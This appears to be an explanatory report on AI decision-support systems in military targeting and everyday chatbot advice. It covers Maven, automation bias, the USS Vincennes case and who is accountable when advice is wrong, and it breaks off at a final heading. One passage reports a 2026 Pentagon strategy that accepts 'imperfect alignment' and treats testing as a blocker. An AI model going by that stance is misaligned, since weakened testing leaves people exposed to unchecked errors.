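# AI Advice in War and Everyday Life: Whether to Use It, and Who Is Accountable When It Is Wrong

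## What it means for AI to advise on a decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Such systems date from the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), and doctors as well as soldiers came to use decision support. With artificial intelligence (AI), developers train the software to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data instead of writing every rule themselves.

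People now receive AI advice on decisions that vary widely in importance. A military planner gets a list of proposed targets, a doctor gets a warning about a patient, an official gets a fraud score, and a private user gets an answer from a chatbot. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an analysis on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes AI decision support as fully integrated into today's armed conflicts. Most of this support comes before the use of force, in planning, targeting and judging the effects of attacks. In all these cases a person formally makes the decision. Whether people should rely on the advice, and who should answer for it when it is wrong, depends a good deal on how much of the work the software has done before that person sees the advice.

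### Five steps from information to action

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four types of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For AI advice, it helps to split selection into recommending an option and choosing one, which gives five steps. The table applies these steps to a proposed air strike and to a person who asks a chatbot about sudden calf pain.

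| Step | A proposed air strike | A pain in the calf |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Drones, satellites and radio intercepts supply data; software filters it | The person types a description; the chatbot asks follow-up questions |
| Interpreting | Image recognition labels a parked vehicle as a missile launcher | The chatbot matches the description to possible causes |
| Recommending | Software places the vehicle on a ranked target list and proposes a munition | The chatbot suggests rest, or a doctor's visit the same day |
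| Deciding | A commander approves or refuses the strike | The person chooses what to do |
| Acting | An aircrew releases the weapon | The person goes to a clinic or stays at home |

AI takes part only in the first three rows, but much of what settles the outcome happens there. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) condenses published military doctrine into a targeting cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Force is used only during execution, but the decision to use it can originate in either earlier phase. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. A commander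 who approves a strike is therefore judging a long chain of work done by other people and by programs.

Software can describe a situation, for instance by marking vehicles on a map, predict what will happen, such as where a convoy will be at dawn, or recommend a course of action. One product may do some or all of these, and even a product that only describes can steer the choice. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system that ranks potential targets and so influences which of them the user sees. They add that such systems can distort the picture without malfunctioning, since designers build them to strip out complexity. A chatbot asked about the calf pain can also steer the person without giving any instruction. If it lists a strain, a cramp and a bruise, the person may never think of a blood clot. And if the person forgot to mention a ten-hour flight the day before, the chatbot had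 little reason to mention a clot.

For this reason Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", which suggests that the software strengthens the person's judgement. Whether it does has to be checked case by case.

### Why "AI" covers very different tools

Some decision-support systems don't use machine learning. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed follows a fixed formula and always gives the same output for the same input. Machine learning systems are harder to inspect, and they vary widely. The kinds that matter most for advice are image recognition models, ranking models and large language models.

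An image-recognition system learns from labelled pictures to label new ones. Clearview AI, an American company, offered Ukraine a face-recognition system and claimed to hold two billion images from Russian social media. The typical failure is a false match, which may be more common for some groups of people than for others.

A ranking model gives each person or object a score and sorts the list. The best-known military example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to nominate people as targets. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Wood and colleagues summarise the analysts as saying that the system combines phone and messaging records, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score. The conclusion can be wrong even if every input is correct, because someone who is not a fighter may still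 move house often and phone people under suspicion. Somebody also has to choose the score above which a person counts as a suspect, which is a policy decision even when the score looks like a measurement. Hospitals face the same choice when they rank patients by their risk of deterioration, though their purpose is to help the people they flag.

A large language model, the basis of today's chatbots, is an AI system trained on text to answer questions and draft documents. It typically fails by producing a fluent, confident statement that is false, or a tidy summary that omits the important detail. Systems that process speech have additional problems. Wood and colleagues discuss a product from the company Primer that transcribes and translates Russian audio and condenses it into bullet points. A system with too little training in a dialect could wrongly treat a harmless local expression as suspicious.

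Wood and colleagues conclude that a criticism of one system often does not apply to another, and they would drop the word "AI" from policy debates as far as possible. Most readers will not want to go that far, and the advice is hard to follow because large products mix the tools. MetaConstellation, from the American data company Palantir, combines image recognition, text analysis and a feature for asking questions in plain English. Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting and planning software. An error in such a product can begin in an image label and reach the commander in a well-written paragraph. Still, the advice is sound in one respect, because nobody can answer "Is AI accurate enough?" without knowing which tool and task are meant.

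### Advice, autonomous weapons and automated decisions

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It decides and acts as well as carrying out the earlier steps, but only within limits that people set beforehand, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from a decision-support system by how harm comes about. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends on whether that person can challenge, correct or disregard the recommendation.

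A fully automated civil decision is the peacetime counterpart of the autonomous weapon. For example, software refuses a loan or stops a benefit payment, and no official reviews the case before the letter goes out. If the software instead proposes the refusal to an official who can reverse it, it is a decision-support system.

The same machine can advise an operator or act on its own. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Some Ukrainian manufacturers sell drones with "last mile" autonomy, which a pilot flies unless jamming cuts the link, in which case onboard software completes the attack. The distinction can also blur without any change in equipment. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision-support system is in practice serving as an autonomous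 weapon when the pace is high and an operator passively approves each recommendation.

The distinction matters because most of the rules so far concern weapons. The central one in the United States is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it applies only to weapon systems. Targeting software that only makes recommendations and isn't connected to a weapon appears to fall outside it.

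The position at the United Nations is similar. A group of government experts there has spent years on lethal autonomous weapons, and Sari (2026) quotes its chair's description of them as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human". Even this description is contested, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a continuing gap. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the definition in the group's draft report, along with a requirement of human judgement and control. A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November states agreed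 only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. As of mid-2025, Blanchard and Bruun had found no international forum devoted to regulating military decision support.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an automated action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human approval or supervision.

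The differences between levels are small on a scale of automation by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, gives a revised version with eight levels. At level four, the computer suggests options and proposes one of them. At level five, it chooses an action and performs it if the human approves. At level six, it performs the action unless the human disapproves, so if the operator is distracted for thirty seconds, the computer will act at level six but not at level five.

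The American military definition of "in the loop" is looser than the everyday one. It covers weapons that engage only targets a human operator has selected, including guided missiles that need no steering after launch. By this definition, a strike still has a human in the loop if software proposed the target and an operator accepted it, even after only a brief look. The directive uses "human judgment" to mean broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

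A person's place in the loop is weak evidence of the quality of their involvement, a point that Nadibaidze and colleagues draw from earlier research on autonomy in weapons. Human oversight demands more, because the person needs both the power and the practical ability to check, correct or refuse what an AI system recommends. A nurse who may overrule a program but has no time to examine the patient lacks that practical ability.

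### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, an analyst approves the strike because the label reads "launcher", although the drone footage shows a water truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. The map shows no protected site near the target, so nobody checks whether the building next door is a clinic. Or a person's calf begins to swell, and they wait because the chatbot gave no warning. Omissions are harder to notice afterwards because they leave no bad recommendation on record.

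Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which someone rejects an automated recommendation they should have followed. A commander who saw the software mislabel a tractor last week may ignore its correct warning today that a building is a school.

A bad outcome does not prove that the user made either mistake. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100 and its user has no other information and no way to check its advice. Following it every time is reasonable, even though it will be wrong in five cases out of a hundred. Following the advice is automation bias if the user had contrary evidence in view, or had time to look for some and did not. Researchers therefore need to know how accurate the advice was and what else the user could have known. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make either mistake.

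### Blame, explanation and compensation

When advice goes wrong, "who is responsible?" can be a question about moral responsibility, accountability or liability. Suppose a hospital's software recommends sending a patient home, a doctor agrees, and the patient collapses that night. Moral responsibility concerns blame. The doctor may deserve it if the warning signs were plain, but may not if any careful colleague would have done the same. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The hospital's management may have to explain to a regulator why it bought the software and how it trained the staff. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, which the law may place on the hospital even if nobody there deserves blame.

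The example also involves the system's developer and its deployer, the hospital. Both may have acted with reasonable care, and so may the doctor. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. Blanchard and Bruun identify two sources of the difficulty of assigning blame in military systems. Many people shape a system between its design and its use, and it can be hard to explain why a complex model produced a particular output. The law does not hold the software responsible. The ICRC states in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions involving the use of force, but this does not settle which humans are responsible.

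There are three competing positions on these questions. Supporters of AI advice think people should use it where it makes decisions better or faster, as long as a person with real authority makes the decision and is accountable for the result. Critics would keep it out of the gravest decisions, especially those about whom to kill, because they doubt that a person under pressure can still judge the machine's proposals independently. A third group looks beyond the individual user and would hold the organisations that build, buy and deploy these systems responsible for their errors.

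## The case for AI advice with a person deciding

Supporters of AI advice point out that people who make serious decisions often have more information than they have time to read. If software does the sorting, they argue, a person can spend the time on judgement and still answer for the result. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made a military version of this argument in March 2026, in the second week of the American air campaign against Iran. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation Epic Fury* quotes him as saying that AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

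Supporters differ widely in how cautious they are. Pentagon leaders stress speed. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) support military decision aids under certain conditions. Companies that offer chatbots to the public argue mainly that many people have nobody else to ask.

### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System is now the project's main product. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pieces together how the system works from demonstrations, company documents and interviews.

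The system first gathers data. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. The results appear on one map, which also outlines friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

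When a user selects a target, an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that Maven also generates courses of action. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that these include the direction of attack and the munitions. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the effects. Maven can then process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Stanley says this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

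In late 2024, Palantir added Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, to the system. Analysts can now question the system in ordinary English, and the model can look for patterns across thousands of detections or suggest what an enemy intends. Analysts can't check a suggestion about intentions by looking at an image, as they can when the system draws a box around a truck.

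### How much faster, and who measured it

CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. GZERO Media (2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. All of these numbers measure output, so they don't show what share of the targets was wrong.

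Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, makes a better argument for speed. He says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Software that gathers the data could give them more time to think, and CSIS accepts that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. The benefit depends on how commanders use the time saved. A tenfold rise in strikes suggests that they used at least some of it to attack more targets.

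The best-known productivity claim is that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The study does not define "match" or give target counts, times or error rates for either cell, and it omits details of the system because the military was still using it. It also compares performance in exercises, some with live fire at practice targets, with that of a cell in a real war.

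The claim may still be true, since a large saving in staff is plausible when software replaces manual copying between systems. But it is an assessment drawn from people who built and used Maven, and it has since been repeated as a firmer claim. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco compared staff numbers. The ratio of two thousand staff to twenty is also a hundred to one, so it may have been misreported as a ratio of time.

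### What the accuracy figures cover

There are fewer public figures on accuracy, and they are older. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. The training images came mostly from deserts, and the software did worse elsewhere.

Earlier reports of Maven's accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 percent for people, vehicles and buildings a week after the first combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both may be right, because "accuracy" can refer to different things. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them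 but also labels 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but more than half of its 180 detections are false. The second number matters more to a commander, because each false detection could lead to a strike on the wrong thing.

Image recognition has improved a great deal since these results, so 60 percent is not a reliable figure for the software in use today. No public figure has replaced it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" without giving a number, and the CSIS account gives speeds but no error rates. The public case for Maven therefore includes measurements of its speed but not of its accuracy.

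Supporters can reply that users are there to catch the errors, and they have some evidence. Probasco found that soldiers in the exercises switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Another time, soldiers saw performance drop as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Those soldiers had engineers beside them and time to compare the output with what they could see.

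### People also make mistakes without AI

Any fair test of AI advice has to compare it with what people do without it. Kahn and colleagues point out that rejecting good advice can do as much harm as trusting bad advice, and they give the example of the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

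The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives a different account. It says that Aegis collected accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civil air corridor, but did not identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had advertised the system as able to do so. The crew had accurate evidence that the flight was civilian, but Aegis made no recommendation for them to accept or reject.

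The errors began when an operator picked up a stray signal, a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The operator had aimed the identification equipment at the airfield, which military aircraft also used, and the equipment did not follow the airliner unless somebody moved it by hand. Shortly before the captain decided to fire, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the operator's own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on without doing so. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, thought this report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably did not decide the matter, given how little time the captain had.

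*The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, puts some of the fault in the computer. The captain asked about the aircraft using a track number that the system had by then reassigned to an American jet, so the answer he got, "descending", was true of the jet. The account also reports that Carlson, on the nearby USS Sides, judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, which had Aegis, had better information.

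So the case supports a modest version of the argument. People under stress misread accurate data, and a clearer display might have saved the flight. Crowe recommended showing the crew whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But the case is a poor example of people overruling a machine that was right, and the crew already had substantial help. Carlson's silence counts against the supporters, because he stayed quiet partly out of trust in a more advanced system.

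In a plainer example that Kraus relates from Manson's book, an American drone strike made without Maven killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. One member of the Maven team argued that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance to the project had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but in the old tests the machine scored 60 percent and analysts scored 84. Still, an algorithm that spots a child at the edge of the picture could save a life even if it is worse than analysts on average, provided someone looks at what it flags.

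Better individual decisions may also fail to reduce total harm. For example, a force might make 100 strikes and get 10 wrong. If AI advice halves its error rate to 5 percent but it then makes 1,000 strikes, it gets 50 wrong. Kraus raises this possibility and considers the net effect of automation on civilian deaths unclear. Supporters who argue that AI advice reduces errors per strike also need to say how many strikes there will be.

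### People with no professional to ask

In everyday life, the case for AI advice is largely about access. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, who sent some 18 billion messages a week. They used software to sort a sample of conversations by topic. About 29 percent of messages sought practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to questions. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7 percent, or about a billion messages a week, though some of these were about beauty rather than health. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent. The study has no separate category for money or law.

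More recently, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health care, and that seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) covered a narrower category, emotional or personal conversations, and found that they made up 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude.

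The companies' argument depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Someone with a swollen calf at eleven at night may be choosing between a chatbot, a web search and going to bed. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may otherwise sign the landlord's letter unread. Advice much worse than a professional's can still be useful to these people if it is better than what they would have done without it.

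The usage figures do not show how many people who consult a chatbot outside clinic hours have no doctor, and how many could see one in the morning but decide not to after using the chatbot. For the second group, the chatbot has replaced better advice. Heavy use also does not prove that the answers are good. OpenAI presents its health service as supporting medical care, not replacing it, which leaves the choice and much of the risk with the user.

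### Does responsibility stay clear?

Supporters say that because a person decides, everyone knows who is responsible. This is formally true, but knowing who decided does not settle who must answer for a mistake, as the Vincennes inquiry shows.

Nobody disputed that the captain made the decision to fire. Crist supported that decision given the information the captain had, but sent a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude report. That officer had testified about the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard, held that officers in combat must rely on their teams, and placed the main responsibility on Iran. He recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Each person had relied on someone else, and decision-support software adds one more source that officers can say they had no reason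 to doubt.

The pace of decisions further weakens the formal answer. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped firing units would use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If 20 people shared that load equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume they preserve human judgement. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, officials blamed human error, which does not identify who was responsible.

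The claim holds better when the person has time, independent information and real freedom to refuse the advice. Careful supporters accept this, and the conditions they set are meant to give the person all three.

### The conditions, and the Pentagon's hurry

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) sets out CSET's conditions for commanders, the first of which concerns scope. Software can predict where a shell will land because physics governs its flight, but there is no comparable model for what the enemy will do, and that question will never have a certain answer. Few of the military's older models that go beyond physics were ever adequately validated, and commanders used them anyway. A system may also fail when conditions differ from its training data, and data on actual combat are scarce.

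Commanders should decide in advance when and where their staff may use a system. Operators should train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly. Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI risks who records errors by the software and its users, much as the services already record accidents. These records would help with accountability, because an investigator could find out whether an operator knew of a weakness and whether anyone had reported it before.

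The Pentagon's leadership has set other priorities. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, declares in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 that "speed wins". It accepts "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. The department wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and lets a board that meets monthly waive requirements not set by statute. One project would develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memorandum does not require human oversight, although the directive on autonomous weapons has a separate rule on human judgement.

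It is hard to see how a unit could follow both documents, because operators who had just learned one model's weaknesses would receive another model with different ones a few weeks later. The strategy also requires the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which limits the conditions suppliers can set. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused that wording to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk.

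Private users have even fewer of the safeguards CSET asks for. Nobody tests their knowledge of a chatbot's limits before they ask it about chest pain, or records the answers it gets wrong. To provide the same safeguards in everyday life, the company that offers the chatbot will have to test it, limit what it is for, and record its errors.

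## The case for keeping AI advice out of grave decisions

Critics doubt that testing, training and enough time can make AI advice safe for the gravest decisions, because the advice changes how people decide as well as what they know. Few of them mind if a program counts trucks or translates a radio message, but they object when its output largely determines who is attacked, who is detained or who loses an income.

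### What the critics would forbid

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also calls on states to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force. Before lifting the moratorium, states would have to ensure that their systems were predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, did not run on unreliable data or data collected in breach of human rights, and worked at a speed and scale that users could keep up with. Every decision to use force would also have to be informed and deliberate.

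The word "basis" is ambiguous. If software proposes a target and analysts confirm it from independent sources, the strike still has an AI basis on a strict reading, but not on a looser one. The strict reading would stop much of what the Maven Smart System does. The moratorium could also last a long time, because explainability is a hard condition to meet. As Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, even developers can't fully trace how models trained on large datasets reach their outputs.

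The Red Cross asks for less. ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, includes 16 preliminary recommendations on decision support. Two of them are outright prohibitions. States must never build these systems into the command and control of nuclear weapons, and the systems must not produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Other uses are open to armed forces within limits:

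- Users may not treat an AI output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and must check it against all other intelligence reasonably available.
- Forces should first ask whether they need such a tool at all, and then use it only for tasks for which they have rigorously tested and reviewed it.
- They should consider slowing down on purpose at certain points, a practice that soldiers call tactical patience.
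- They should review how the system and its users performed, and have a way to suspend it when problems appear.
- Only human authorities can properly decide whether to detain someone and for how long, and they should stay in direct contact with detainees.

The ICRC also sees humanitarian uses for AI advice, such as tracking where civilians are, recognising protective emblems and choosing a weapon that does less harm. Its strongest language is about autonomous weapons. In a joint appeal in August 2026, reported in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN and Red Cross warned that machines targeting humans autonomously would cross "a moral red line", but even then they did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Viveros Álvarez (2024), an outside contributor to the ICRC's blog, takes a harder position on advice. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems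 in military targeting support* opposes relying on AI to identify, select or engage targets at all.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo object mainly to the idea that decision support is harmless because it only assists. They examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 and argue that the software has taken on core parts of targeting and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. They want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, but do not propose a ban. Dorsey would build fixed points for legal deliberation into the targeting process, slow it down where the stakes are high, and have commanders train by comparing a proposed strike with past cases instead of with a numerical limit.

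### Can a statistic show that harm is excessive?

In the law of war, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose software predicts that bombing a bridge will kill six civilians. Even if the prediction is accurate, it does not settle whether six deaths are excessive, because that depends on what the enemy uses the bridge for and how much its loss would matter. The law provides no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. A developer could program one in, but would then be making the judgement in advance, knowing nothing about this bridge.

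Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, gives an example of how numbers can influence judgements of proportionality. American forces used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which a commander could approve a strike without asking a higher authority. The value did not define what the law allowed, but Dorsey worries that commanders start to treat such a figure as an acceptable number of deaths, and that AI estimates will strengthen the habit. The United States introduced these values in 2011 and had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018, so the habit is older than today's AI.

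That history also supports the case for using AI advice. In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, Gunneflo and Noll (2023) describe legal commentaries as an "analogue" form of decision support and argue that AI fits easily into proportionality because proportionality has come to rest on weighing costs against benefits. If they are right, the human judgement that critics want to protect already resembles a calculation. A commander without AI may rely on a casualty table, a staff summary and a rule of thumb.

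Courts and welfare offices face a similar problem. A risk score may show that 30 percent of people like the defendant commit another offence, but it can't show whether a 30 percent risk justifies keeping this defendant from a job and children. Boston University describes an exercise in which students wrote programs to enforce a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. For the same 66-minute drive, a program that followed the letter of the law issued 498 tickets, and one that followed its intent issued one. The driver had rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles an hour. The second program shows that software can apply a sensible judgement if its programmers make one first, but it will then apply that judgement to everyone, including a driver rushing to a hospital.

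A chatbot complicates the argument because its answers read like judgements. If someone asks whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home, it can describe the risk of a fall and also write a thoughtful paragraph about the parent's wish to stay at home. But it has only a few typed lines about the parent, whom the family has known for decades. Still, an exhausted family may be glad of an outside view, and a friend or family doctor might not know much more than the chatbot was told.

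Some versions of this argument claim too much. Dorsey writes that algorithmic systems can't handle ambiguity because they process data deterministically. But machine learning models work with probabilities, as Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) point out in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. In a summary of Woodcock's earlier research, the Asser Institute (2023) says that decision-support systems "currently lack the capacity" for the value judgements that proportionality requires, a claim that has to be tested again with each generation of models.

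Wood and Rebera's more lasting claim is that nobody can reduce practical judgement to rules. A system may correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets and still miss a reason to spare them. For example, the law permits an attack on a soldier bathing in a river, but a commander might decently decide against it. They add that if people could write such judgement as rules, somebody would probably have programmed it. This argument does not apply to machine learning, which can pick up from examples what nobody has managed to write down. Wood and Rebera do not want to keep AI out, and they think people of good character and judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about what the systems do.

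### Advice that arrives before the person has thought

A recommendation can also steer a decision by coming first. Woodcock and Dorsey call targeting software a "choice architecture", an arrangement that shapes how people see their options. Operators still decide, but they increasingly approve the software's outputs and less often question the intelligence behind them.

AI advice can distort a commander's judgement through anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls later estimates towards it. Suppose the software predicts five civilian deaths, and a later report says two families have moved in next door to the target. A commander who starts from five may raise the estimate to eight, while someone who started with the families might have said fifteen. Ranked lists also steer people, since a commander comparing three ways to bomb a building may not consider leaving it alone.

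The same thing can happen in a welfare office. An official who sees a fraud warning at the top of a file may take a late form as a sign of concealment, when without the warning they might have thought it was merely late. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues more broadly that AI systems are not neutral tools that help officials do more cheaply what they would have done anyway. In private life, a person who asks a chatbot whether to end a friendship has usually told it only one side of the quarrel. If the answer lists the friend's actions as warning signs, the person may stop questioning their own behaviour.

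People also frame decisions for each other. A chief of staff brings the commander three options with the preferred one on top, a social worker's summary influences how the file is read, and a friend says "I never liked him". On the USS Vincennes, an operator's spoken report gave the captain a false picture. Framing is therefore a reason to exclude AI only if something makes AI's framing worse than people's.

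Two differences between AI and human advisers may justify keeping AI advice out of grave decisions. First, caseworkers have different biases, which partly cancel out across an office, whereas a single model can bias thousands of cases in the same direction. Second, a commander can ask a staff officer what they left out and why. The commander can ask a large language model the same question, but its answer may not describe how it produced the recommendation.

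Speed makes both problems harder to fix. Woodcock and Dorsey defend delays in a process, which engineers call friction, as the time when "verification, doubt, and legal assessment occur". Armed forces may reply that war leaves no time for these checks, but Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This is convincing when the army sets the pace, as when it plans an air campaign, but much less so when missiles are already heading for a ship.

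### Skills that fade without practice

Dorsey also warns that commanders who repeatedly follow AI recommendations may lose the ability to judge a strike without them. Supporters rely mainly on the user to catch the software's errors. Losing that ability would undermine this safeguard, because users learned to catch errors by doing the work that the software now does.

One study found that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support, which is some evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's skills. It does not show that people get worse at weighing lives against military advantage, which is a different skill and much harder to measure. In a welfare office, the effect might appear first among new staff. An official with twenty years of experience can disagree with an AI's score because they remember similar families, but a recruit who has only seen files with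 scores attached has no such memories.

With a chatbot, the skill at risk may be an ordinary one, such as working out how to apologise. Asking for help with one difficult letter doesn't weaken it, but someone who asks before every difficult conversation gets less practice at imagining how the other person feels. People can also learn this from good advice, as they do from parents and novels.

Some skills are not worth preserving. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, and don't need to. Armed forces can also maintain skills by training without the software, as pilots do when they practise flying by hand. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. If they are right, software that handles routine sorting could leave a tired commander with more judgement for the hard cases.

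Officers get practice in making grave decisions when they handle hard cases themselves. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* argues that AI decision support could help with nearly any military problem that involves large amounts of varied data. The more of these problems an army hands over to AI, the fewer chances its officers have to practise, and the more it depends on deliberate training to make up for the lost practice.

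### A decision by someone who can answer for it

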